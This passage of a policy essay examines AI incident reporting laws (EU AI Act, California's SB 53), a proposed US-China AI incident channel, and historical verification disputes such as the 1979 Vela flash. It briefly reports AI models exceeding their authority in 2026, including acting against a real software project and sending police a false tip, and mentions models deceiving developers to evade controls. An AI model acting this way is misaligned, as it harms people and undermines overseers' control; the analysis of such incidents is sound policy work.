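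Horowitz renewed the proposal in 2026 and expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. Shugart likewise warns that the United States, China or both may set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis between them. This may be because a government that already expects an attack will still think one about as likely as not after it receives a prompt and honest message (fourth row of the table). But most of the agreement's value may come in the years before a crisis, when each side could learn how often the other's drones really go astray.

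The idea has attracted little money or attention. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the agreement was feasible. One participant at a related workshop thought that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for such systems that day than on all previous days combined.

### New drones and unfinished rules

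Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, a UN conference in Geneva decided to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The dispute is mostly about which weapons to allow and how much control humans must keep, and an accord on those questions would not by itself require anyone to report a misfire.

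The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. A memo of November 30 sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to start operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, though according to the memo the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers.

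If the Pentagon keeps to its timetable, the command will be running before the UN talks are due to finish. More American drones will then be operating near other countries' forces, and some will malfunction. The United States and its rivals could agree to warn each other by phone about stray drones without waiting for the UN, since they would not have to settle which weapons are legal first.

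## Does silence undercut incident reporting, at home and between the United States and China?

A government can warn a rival about a stray drone or AI agent only after somebody has told it about the incident. The unit that launched a weapon would normally do so, but for most other AI systems the report has to come from a company, which may prefer to say nothing. The European Union and California now require some companies to report serious AI incidents, so officials there should hear about more of them. But the rules exclude much of what rival states do to each other, and they rarely require anyone to tell the public.

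### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as safety components of an electricity network, to report these incidents to national authorities. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

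Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay," which leaves them plenty of room to decide how soon to report. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included no major Chinese developer.

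California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. They must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk," meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The law requires a report without any harm only when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, and the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

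| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | National authorities for high-risk systems; the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm; 5 for a serious cyber breach under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger |
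| Who else may read it | Other EU authorities, under a duty of confidentiality | The governor, legislature, other state agencies and federal government, if the office passes it on |
| Security exemption | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Catastrophic risks from lawful activity of the federal government |

### What a state can lawfully keep to itself

Suppose state A, which found B's agent in its power grid, belongs to the EU. The AI Act does not require the grid operator to report the intrusion, because the operator did not supply the agent. B's intelligence service did supply it, but is exempt because it uses the agent exclusively for national security. The company whose model runs the agent might have to report, if it sells the model in the EU and knows about the intrusion. But copying passwords is probably not serious harm, so the company's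 duty may depend on whether it signed the code and whether the intrusion counts as a serious breach.

NIS2, a separate EU directive on cybersecurity, does require the grid operator to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. But these go to A's own authorities, and NIS2 does not oblige a government to share information if doing so would harm its essential security interests. A's government would therefore know within about a day, and could lawfully keep most of what it knew from other grid operators, AI developers and the public.

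The EU's AI Act exempts military uses of AI, regardless of who built the system or whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If an army uses a commercial chatbot, the Act still covers civilian use of the chatbot but not the army's. The Act would not have covered the chatbot error that almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship, both because the use was military and because the operation stopped before anyone came to harm.

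SB 53 has no general military exemption, but it allows California to accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require companies to tell the state anything. If Congress or a federal agency created such a rule and California accepted it, a company could satisfy state law by reporting to the federal government, which could classify the report. That would be reasonable if a foreign state stole a model, but it would also let the federal government decide whether anyone else heard about the theft.

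Even reports that reach the authorities stay mostly private. California exempts them from its public records law. From January 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but without company names or anything that would compromise national security. EU authorities may share confidential reports with regulators abroad only under an agreement that keeps them confidential. Western authorities could therefore learn of an incident involving an American model and a Chinese victim without anyone in Beijing hearing about it.

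Secrecy of this kind can also help reporting. Wei and Heim's point about fines applies here, since companies are more candid when they do not expect punishment or embarrassment. American pilots report near misses to a NASA programme that removes identifying details before publishing the reports, and other pilots learn from them. But the anonymity works because there are many pilots. If only three or four serious incidents a year involve two rival states, readers will guess which states were involved. A government that wants to protect a secret will then prefer to publish nothing.

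Chinese officials probably learn of incidents sooner than American officials do. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure in China have had to report significant cyber incidents within an hour. As Karson and Koh note, China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid people to share details of unpublished software flaws with any organisation abroad except the product's maker. Chinese officials may therefore be better placed than American ones to send a prompt warning, and to prevent anyone else from sending one.

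### How long people waited in 2026

The 2026 incidents in which models exceeded their authority show that information can travel slowly even between friendly parties. Hugging Face waited five days for OpenAI to come forward publicly, and the Australian government did not hear about the Medicare intrusion for about three months. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the intrusion happened during internal training and evaluation, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

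In July, a Claude model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing acted against a real software project. The public learned of it in August, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report carried by ChinaTechNews. The institute published its own investigation in October. That month, Anthropic also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In one July case, a Claude model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Fortune.

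Some of these delays arose because the companies had not noticed what their models had done, and a state could be just as slow to notice its own stray agent. None of the delays involved rival governments covering for each other. The new laws probably would not have shortened them much. Nobody died in any of these incidents, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the clause on deception applied. The AI Act excludes most testing of a model before release. It covers tests in real-world conditions, but a company could argue that it never meant its test to reach the real world.

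### Testing escalation rules on ten incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding when an incident needs an international response and tests them on ten documented incidents. The paper uses "escalate" to mean passing an incident up to a level where countries coordinate. Under these rules, an assessor checks each incident against eight criteria in order.

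1. *Causation.* Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is anyone of that?
2. *Scope.* Do existing laws exclude the incident, for example because it is military? If so, the assessor discards it.
3. *Immediate escalation.* Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone copy its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these is enough, even before anyone comes to harm.
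4. *Pattern.* Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a single cluster.
5. *Harm.* What kind of harm has occurred, and is it at least "severe," the fourth of five levels?
6. *Spread.* Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. *Irreversibility.* Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. *Near miss.* Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

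The assessor then escalates the incident, issues an alert so that others can learn from it, or discards it. Of the ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The Chinese-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 was the only incident in the sample involving a state's hackers that went straight to escalation. It is unclear which of the three conditions for immediate escalation it met, since the hackers misused Claude through accounts that Anthropic was able to ban. Two clusters of Russian influence operations also led to escalation.

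The most important result for rival states is the exclusion of Lavender and The Gospel, AI systems that the Israeli military reportedly used to choose targets. The rules dropped this case from the sample at the second criterion, before anyone considered how much harm it had done. Gomez and colleagues deferred to the military exclusions in existing law rather than proposing one themselves. Because the criteria are applied in order, an assessor who followed the rules for the near-boarding of the Chinese ship would never reach the eighth criterion, which is meant to catch events of that kind.

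Gomez and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in the AI Act and SB 53, as they stood in April 2026, and found four patterns that make regulators likely to miss incidents.

Both laws mostly require reporting only after harm is confirmed. A developer that discovers its model weights were stolen can't see how the thief uses them, so it may never learn that it has a duty to report. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem for diseases by requiring notification of, for example, even a single case of smallpox. The five-day deadline in the Code of Practice reduces the problem for companies that signed the code, but signing was voluntary.

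The laws also treat each incident separately. Suppose B's agents break into the systems of 40 small water companies in A and copy a few passwords from each one. A single company has little to report, but together the intrusions look like preparation for an attack. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms are better in this respect because they require a firm to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

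Other thresholds are hard to apply. A developer cannot easily tell from its logs whether somebody has breached EU fundamental rights law. California's numerical thresholds are clear, but so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people could fall well below them. Finally, laws written for events with a beginning and an end are poorly suited to continuous harm, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on a small share of a very large number of users. This weakness matters less for relations between rival states, except perhaps for slow propaganda campaigns.

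Some caution is warranted because the people who designed the rules also chose the ten incidents and applied the rules to them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Their treatment of two cases is also a little awkward. They escalated, on grounds of severity, both sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok and psychological harm to chatbot users, although neither reached the fourth level in any category by the scale's numerical descriptions.

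They observe that developers usually see the warning signs first and have the least incentive to report them, which is a good argument for making reports mandatory. But they also note that intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and that even perfect access to every developer's records would not have revealed the pattern. In cases like this the government holds the evidence, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 obliges an intelligence agency to report what it finds.

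### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments had been moving slowly towards an incident channel since Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to Karson and Koh, China's foreign ministry then announced an AI dialogue between the governments, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors. On September 20, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the system as one for incidents that threaten national security.

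At the end of that week, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." SI stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The next day China's State Council used nearly the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI," according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed on the new name. Neither the Chinese text nor *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, uses it.

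This is probably only a disagreement over branding, since American officials use SI for the technology in general. But most people would not call a malfunctioning drone or an ordinary chatbot superintelligent, so an American official who did not want to report an accident could use the term as an excuse and argue that the channel was never meant for such accidents. Jiang's request for a shared definition of human control addresses the same kind of problem.

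In a speech on November 10, Bessent added that either nation could use the channel to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models, according to the paraphrase in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). If "its" means the models of the country giving the alert, the channel suits an owner who knows its model has gone wrong better than it suits the victim. A's engineers may have found an agent without knowing whose it is, and they would be calling to ask. Bessent also expected the two sides to share ways of testing models before release and to discuss keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a syndicated report. He warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests coincide.

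Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's major achievements. He did not mention the incident channel in the remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a thin source, reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" but gave no details. At the same meeting Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working. Trump and Xi expect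 to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The Shenzhen agreement could make honest reporting harder, because a government that has promised to keep humans in charge has a new reason to hide its failures to do so. Suppose B's drone sinks A's patrol boat without any human ordering it. B could best reassure A by saying that no one decided to attack, but it would then be admitting that a machine had used lethal force by itself, which looks like a breach of its promise. Bessent spoke of "any" military decisions at one point and "major" military actions at another, so B would probably argue that the sinking was minor, but it would still have a reason to hide what happened.

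### What remains undefined

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what either side must do after an alert, as EconoTimes pointed out two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Nothing published obliges the recipient to reply or even confirm receipt. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

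The reporting threshold matters because it affects what a country can infer from the other's silence. Suppose countries A and B had agreed to report every case in which one of their AI agents enters the other's critical infrastructure. If A found an agent and had heard nothing from B, A could reasonably suspect either that B had sent it or that B did not know where it was. Without an agreed threshold, B might also have noticed the agent and thought the matter too small to report. A could then infer very little from B's silence, though a prompt message could still reassure it, as in the case of a misfiring weapon.

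Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who met in Manhattan, also handle trade talks. If their offices host the channel, it may be one of the first things suspended in a tariff dispute, even though Bessent kept chip controls out of the proposal.

### Two designs

Two proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) supply many of these missing details. Karson Elmgren worked on both, so they are more like two versions of one plan than competing plans, but they differ on how much the channel should do.

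Use of Karson and Koh's narrow line for technical facts would be voluntary. They suggest that the State Department run the American end with help from CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, which already has testing agreements with leading developers. China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese end with help from the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political shocks tend to disrupt military contacts first. They also want officials to exchange routine messages on the line, so that the first real alert does not go to somebody who has never used it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, likewise stress the need to get used to talking before a crisis.

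In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a larger standing body that would agree on definitions, share information regularly, set up notification procedures and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cyber specialists, both military and civilian. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, which presumably includes stray drones.

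They model this body on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in 1998. Under it, officers from the two countries normally meet every year to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

The maritime agreement's record is mixed. In September 2001, the two sides held a special meeting under it in Guam to discuss the Hainan collision. The meeting came five months after the collision and well after the American crew had gone home, so it could help the two sides draw lessons but not manage the crisis. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In October 2023, the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft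 in two years, more than in the previous decade. The suspension need not have caused the intercepts, since bad relations could explain both, but it left the two sides without these talks when they had the most to discuss.

Godek and Elmgren's larger design has one clear advantage in that it includes a review afterwards. India refused a joint investigation of its stray missile partly because it had no standing arrangement for one, or at least could refuse without breaking any. A body that reviews small incidents every year would make refusal more conspicuous, but it would also invite arguments about blame, which Karson and Koh's line is meant to avoid. Their design seems better suited to the first hour after an incident, and Godek and Elmgren's to the months that follow.

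The narrow line excludes attacks that are "clearly adversarial" and traced to a state. Gomez and colleagues deliberately ignore intent because people can rarely establish it in the first hours, and they note that the World Health Organization's rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The two approaches may be closer than they look, because if only clear attacks are excluded, a puzzling agent in a power grid still qualifies on the first day. But if A's investigators later decide that B sent the agent, A must either stop using the line for the case that worries it most or turn a technical exchange into an accusation.

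### How earlier crisis lines have worked

The United States and China already have two hotlines, one between their leaders and one between their defence ministries, called the Defense Telephone Link. Karson and Koh report that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the Hainan collision. A call on the defence line requires 48 hours' notice. China never formally suspended that line, but left it dormant during Pelosi's visit and the balloon incident.

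Better equipment could remove the two-day wait, but a lack of equipment does not explain why nobody answered in 1999 or 2001. Freeman's point about Chinese officials waiting for their leaders may apply, and they may also have refused to talk to show anger. A dedicated AI line would not stop officials from doing either.

Having civilians run the channel may not protect it much. When Beijing cancelled military talks over Taiwan in August 2022, it also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and the return of illegal immigrants, none of which involved Taiwan. Karson and Koh concede that no channel between the two countries is immune to political shocks, and this episode suggests that the difference between military and civilian channels is smaller than they hope.

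Some calls have got through. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that none was coming. He called again in January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. The unanswered calls came after an embassy bombing, a fatal collision and the destruction of a balloon. Milley's calls followed no deadly clash or public humiliation of either side, so Li could take them without seeming to give in.

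Americans learned about Milley's calls only in September 2021, from a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. Trump, president at the time of the calls, suggested that Milley had committed treason. The public sees no benefit when a private call prevents a misunderstanding, but the official who made it can look disloyal if it later becomes known. The list of unanswered calls is also probably misleading, because failures become known when one side complains, whereas both sides may keep a successful call to themselves.

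### What a private channel leaves out

The incidents described so far can be sorted by whether the law would require a report and whether Karson and Koh's line would carry an alert.

| Incident | Duty to report under the AI Act, the code or SB 53 | Alert on the narrow line |
|---|---|---|
| B's agent strays into A's power grid and breaks nothing | Doubtful | Perhaps, if B notices and thinks it dangerous enough |
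| B's spies send the same agent | Doubtful | No |
| Criminals steal model weights | Within five days for companies that signed the code; in California only after harm such as death or injury | Yes |
| B's spies steal them | The same | No, once A is sure who did it |
| A chatbot's error almost leads A to board B's ship | No | Probably not, since A stopped in time |
| B's drone sinks A's boat by mistake | No | Perhaps, though a military line would suit it better |

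A private channel is most useful in cases of stray agents and drones, where both governments want to avoid a fight and one of them knows something that would calm the other. It helps much less with deliberate operations. B will not use the channel to announce its own spying, and might even use it to lie, by reporting an agent it sent on purpose as a malfunction. Advocates of the channel can fairly answer that nobody expects it to stop deliberate attacks, which were always going to need protests, sanctions or better defences.

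The objection has more force if a government treats the channel as a reason to do less elsewhere. After a private call about a stray agent, officials in Washington might consider the matter closed and leave American grid operators with the same vulnerability. They could also refuse to publish anything because Beijing had given them the facts in confidence. Neither government's announcement includes a promise to tell the public. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents shows one way round this, since it lets a state keep technical details confidential while other countries still learn that an accident has happened. Washington and Beijing could at least publish how many alerts they exchange each year, which would let legislators see whether anybody uses the line without revealing any secrets.

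Silence by companies threatens the channel more immediately than silence between governments. If a developer takes two months to notice what its model did, its government cannot alert anyone on the first day. Karson and Koh acknowledge that underdeveloped reporting systems in both countries could cause confusion, but they would set up the channel now because waiting for better systems might take too long. They are probably right, since the channel is inexpensive and the two countries need practice. But if incident reports arrive late or not at all, officials who answer the phone will often have to say that they do not know, and a rival that expects a cover-up may conclude that they are hiding something.

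The channel could discourage companies from reporting. An American developer that expects its government to pass on the details to Beijing may worry about revealing a weakness to Chinese competitors or state hackers. It would then have a reason to delay its report until it had fixed the flaw, or to describe the incident too vaguely to be useful. The government could reduce this fear by promising in advance which facts it would share, such as the time, the systems affected and whether the model was still running, and by leaving out the model's inner workings. A rival trying to decide whether it is under attack needs those basic facts first.

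## Does silence undercut the verification of agreements?

An incident channel works only if the caller wants the other side to know something. A government that has broken an agreement wants to hide the breach, so its partners have to detect it themselves and then decide how to respond, which may include saying nothing.

### From evidence to response

The dispute over North Korea's plutonium followed the usual steps. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars all members except five recognised nuclear powers from building nuclear weapons. In 1992 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much plutonium it had made, but the inspectors' chemical samples did not match that account. American satellite photographs showed two places where it might have hidden waste from undeclared work. In February 1993 the agency showed the photographs to its governing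 board in a closed meeting and demanded access to both sites. North Korea refused, and on April 1 the board found it in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council, which asked it to comply. In 1994 the United States made a deal under which North Korea froze its reactor and could delay access to the two sites for years.

A state that suspects a violation can hold back at several points. It can avoid looking for evidence, keep the pictures it collects to itself, ask for more proof than anyone is likely to get, vote against a finding of violation, or vote for one and impose no penalty. The United States shared its evidence about North Korea early but compromised at the end.

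### The disclosure dilemma

A state may keep quiet even when it badly wants a violator punished. *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, explains why. Publishing intelligence brings an "incrimination benefit," because other states may join in pressing the violator, but also an "adaptation cost" if the people under observation work out how the state knew and change their habits. The state faces a disclosure dilemma only when both are real. Germany's release of drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, for example, allowed Serbian leaders to go back and scatter the evidence. After the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, an internal CIA memo complained that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future."

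Carnegie and Carson think that publishing the conclusion without the details usually fails. Inspectors and judges can do little with a bare assertion, and other governments know that the accuser has a stake in the result. Showing the details only to close allies does not help much either. The United States might trust Britain with raw intelligence about a nuclear site, but it may need Ghana's vote on the IAEA's board.

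Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that can keep secrets. A state gives its evidence to a few officials there, who lock it away, check it against what else they know, and publish only their conclusion. The body needs secure storage, rules on who may read what, and a reputation for impartial technical judgment. It can work even if its security is imperfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems, but its security still kept most others out.

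That exception matters a great deal for AI because the United States and China are surely among the governments best able to break in. A body that could keep secrets from nearly everyone might still fail to keep them from the accused state.

### Nuclear intelligence at the IAEA

Until 1991, the IAEA's inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the agency, compared the agency of those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold." The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme then led the agency to start accepting member states' intelligence about each other, according to Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021).

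Carnegie and Carson tested the effect of this change using data on the intelligence that states gave the agency and every known case of nuclear proliferation. *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), the book's chapter on the subject, reports that as the agency improved its protection of secrets, states shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. An earlier version appeared as *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019).

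The result on sharing is easier to accept than the one on facilities, because other changes at about the same time could also have discouraged governments from building secret plants. The Cold War ended, the United States could organise pressure on violators more easily, and the agency gained wider powers of inspection. It is hard to separate the effects of these changes from those of better document storage.

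A body of this kind also depends on what states choose to give it, and no confidentiality system can make a government hand over evidence against an ally. The United States shares more intelligence with the agency than anyone else, and Ethics & International Affairs notes that this has meant more scrutiny for countries such as Iran and less for American allies such as Pakistan. Pakistan is an imperfect example, since it never joined the NPT and the agency has much less right to inspect it.

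Some member states also dislike verification methods they cannot see. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, wrote that specialists had been changing the IAEA's inspection system for a decade without explaining it to the members. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012), perhaps a dozen states, led by Russia, would not endorse further changes that year, and many members asked the agency's director general to explain them first. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both spies and inspectors, but considers it critical to verification. China would probably side with Russia if an AI inspectorate relied on intelligence that came mostly from the United States.

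### When publicity weakens a rule

In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson give a different reason for silence, one that would apply even if the evidence were not sensitive. Exposing a violation can lead to more violations. Through what they call the threat mechanism, a neighbour that learns of a secret bomb may want one for protection. Through the pessimism mechanism, states further away may conclude that many others are cheating and that the penalty for joining them is small. This second effect should be strongest when a rule is new and few states have committed to it.

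Their mathematical model has a violator, a neighbour, and a well-informed enforcer that wants to preserve the rule. The enforcer hides a violation only if it cannot make the violator stop and the neighbour would break the rule on hearing of it. Otherwise, it does better to publish.

Hiding violations works only while the neighbour takes the enforcer's silence to mean that the rival probably has no bomb programme. Suppose that keeping the rule is worth 5 to the neighbour, having a bomb is worth 3, and being able to match an armed rival is worth another 4. Keeping the rule is better by 2 if the rival has no bomb, and building a bomb is better by 2 if it has one. Because these margins are equal, the neighbour acts on whichever case is more likely. When the enforcer says nothing, either the rival has no programme or the enforcer has hidden one that it could not stop. If the neighbour thinks there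 is a 40% chance that the rival never wanted a bomb, and a 50% chance that the enforcer could have stopped it if it did, the chance of a hidden programme is 60% × 50%, or 30%. This is less than 40%, so the neighbour keeps the rule. But if the neighbour thinks the enforcer had only a 20% chance of stopping a violator, the chance of a hidden programme rises to 48%, and the neighbour builds a bomb even though nobody has announced a violation.

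Carnegie and Carson compare the model with 13 secret nuclear programmes that Washington knew about. They find that Washington concealed five of them, those of Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and Iraq before 1990. In all five cases, American officials thought that the country would not give up its programme and that other countries might follow. Henry Kissinger wrote of Israel's weapons in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself."

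The authors consider other explanations for Washington's silence. Protecting allies cannot alone explain it, since neither India nor Iraq was an ally. Nor can avoiding the embarrassment of failure, since Washington publicised Brazil's programme while expecting Brazil to carry on. These are fair answers, though the authors concede that Pakistan's case has more than one explanation. They also count sharing information privately with other governments as publicity. In South Korea's case, American officials spoke quietly to its potential equipment suppliers and leaked to newspapers, but avoided open criticism. The article therefore leaves more room for discreet enforcement than its title suggests.

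The documents are good evidence of what American officials feared, but weaker evidence that they were right. After India openly exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan continued its own programme, but the main exporting countries also formed a group to restrict nuclear sales. The exposure of Iraq's programme led to stronger inspections. Carnegie and Carson themselves warn that a habit of concealment can erode confidence in a rule, and suggest that American concealment may have been one reason states gave the IAEA more power.

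The argument applies only partly to an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing. If American intelligence discovered that China had secretly trained a forbidden model, Washington could hide the breach from other signatories or from its own hawks. But secrecy would not avoid the threat mechanism, because the country with the most to fear from the breach would already know about it.

### The flash of September 1979

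On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces two flashes because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Israel and South Africa, the main suspects, had joined the 1963 treaty that bans such tests.

The evidence for a test is strong but incomplete. *Double Flash* (Krzyzaniak, 2019) reports that Vela satellites had seen 41 earlier double flashes, all from known nuclear tests. The US Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sound to the area of South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018) adds that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of some Australian sheep would fit fallout from a small explosion in the surrounding ocean. However, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) notes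 that the satellite was more than two years past its design life and that the signal had some unusual features. American aircraft found no fallout, but the Air Force took several days to send them, a delay that John Deutch, then a senior energy official, later called "chillingly bad," and they may have gone too late.

The government never settled on an answer. In October 1979, a panel of scientists working for the CIA thought the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion. The White House then appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineer at MIT, who concluded that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear event" and suggested that a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite. Their view became the semi-official position. Another study, by several agencies, only assumed there had been a test because the National Security Council had asked it to, according to the summary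 in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. President Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test.

Officials had plenty of reasons to prefer that the cause of the flash remain in doubt. Carter had brokered the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months earlier, and a finding that Israel was responsible could have forced him to consider sanctions. Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide, recalls a State Department official warning him that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept calling the event a test. A senior military intelligence official called the Ruina report a "whitewash."

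But a motive does not prove that anyone distorted the result. *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, by Cohen and Burr, describes a 2019 reunion of people involved, at which panel member Richard Muller said that people who knew these scientists would find the idea of political pressure laughable. Deutch still thought there had been no test. John Despres, who had worked on proliferation at the CIA, gave what may be the best explanation. The intelligence could not meet the standard of proof for taking action, which suited everyone, so nobody needed to apply pressure. Another participant remembered Ruina saying that his job had been "to see if there was any other explanation than a nuclear explosion," though Muller denied that this represented the panel's view. A test seems more likely than not, but Krzyzaniak's charge that the administration pushed its theory contrary to the evidence is too simple.

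Vela was only partly a disclosure dilemma. The Navy's listening system was secret, but everyone knew the satellites existed, and Washington had little wish to incriminate Israel. A body that kept secrets would not have overcome that reluctance, though wider access to the evidence might have. The organisation set up under the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests runs its own network of sensors and sends the data to all its member states. It leaves them to judge whether an explosion was nuclear, but no single government can withhold the recordings.

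### Private complaints about missiles

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and their missile launchers in a separate agreement. Each side used satellites to check that the other was complying. They took disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, two delegations that met in Geneva at least twice a year and could publish their proceedings only if both agreed.

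The Standing Consultative Commission settled a number of disputes in its first years, according to a summary that the State Department gave the Senate in 1978. The Americans complained that the Soviets had used an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles in flight, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviets complained that shelters over American missile silos hid them from satellites, and the Americans later made the shelters smaller. In 1976 Soviet delegates admitted, before the Americans could raise it, that the Soviet Union had missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers. They agreed to finish by June 1 and to keep new missile submarines from starting sea trials until then, and they did both. A public accusation would probably have made that admission harder.

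The commission was much less successful with a large radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they could not easily guide a defence of the interior. In 1983, American satellites found this one hundreds of kilometres inside the border, facing across Siberia. Soviet delegates said it was for tracking objects in space. President Reagan publicly accused Moscow of a violation in early 1984, but neither the accusation nor the commission's talks changed Moscow's position while it still wanted the radar. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach only in 1989, after Gorbachev had made many other changes, and the Soviet Union then dismantled the radar.

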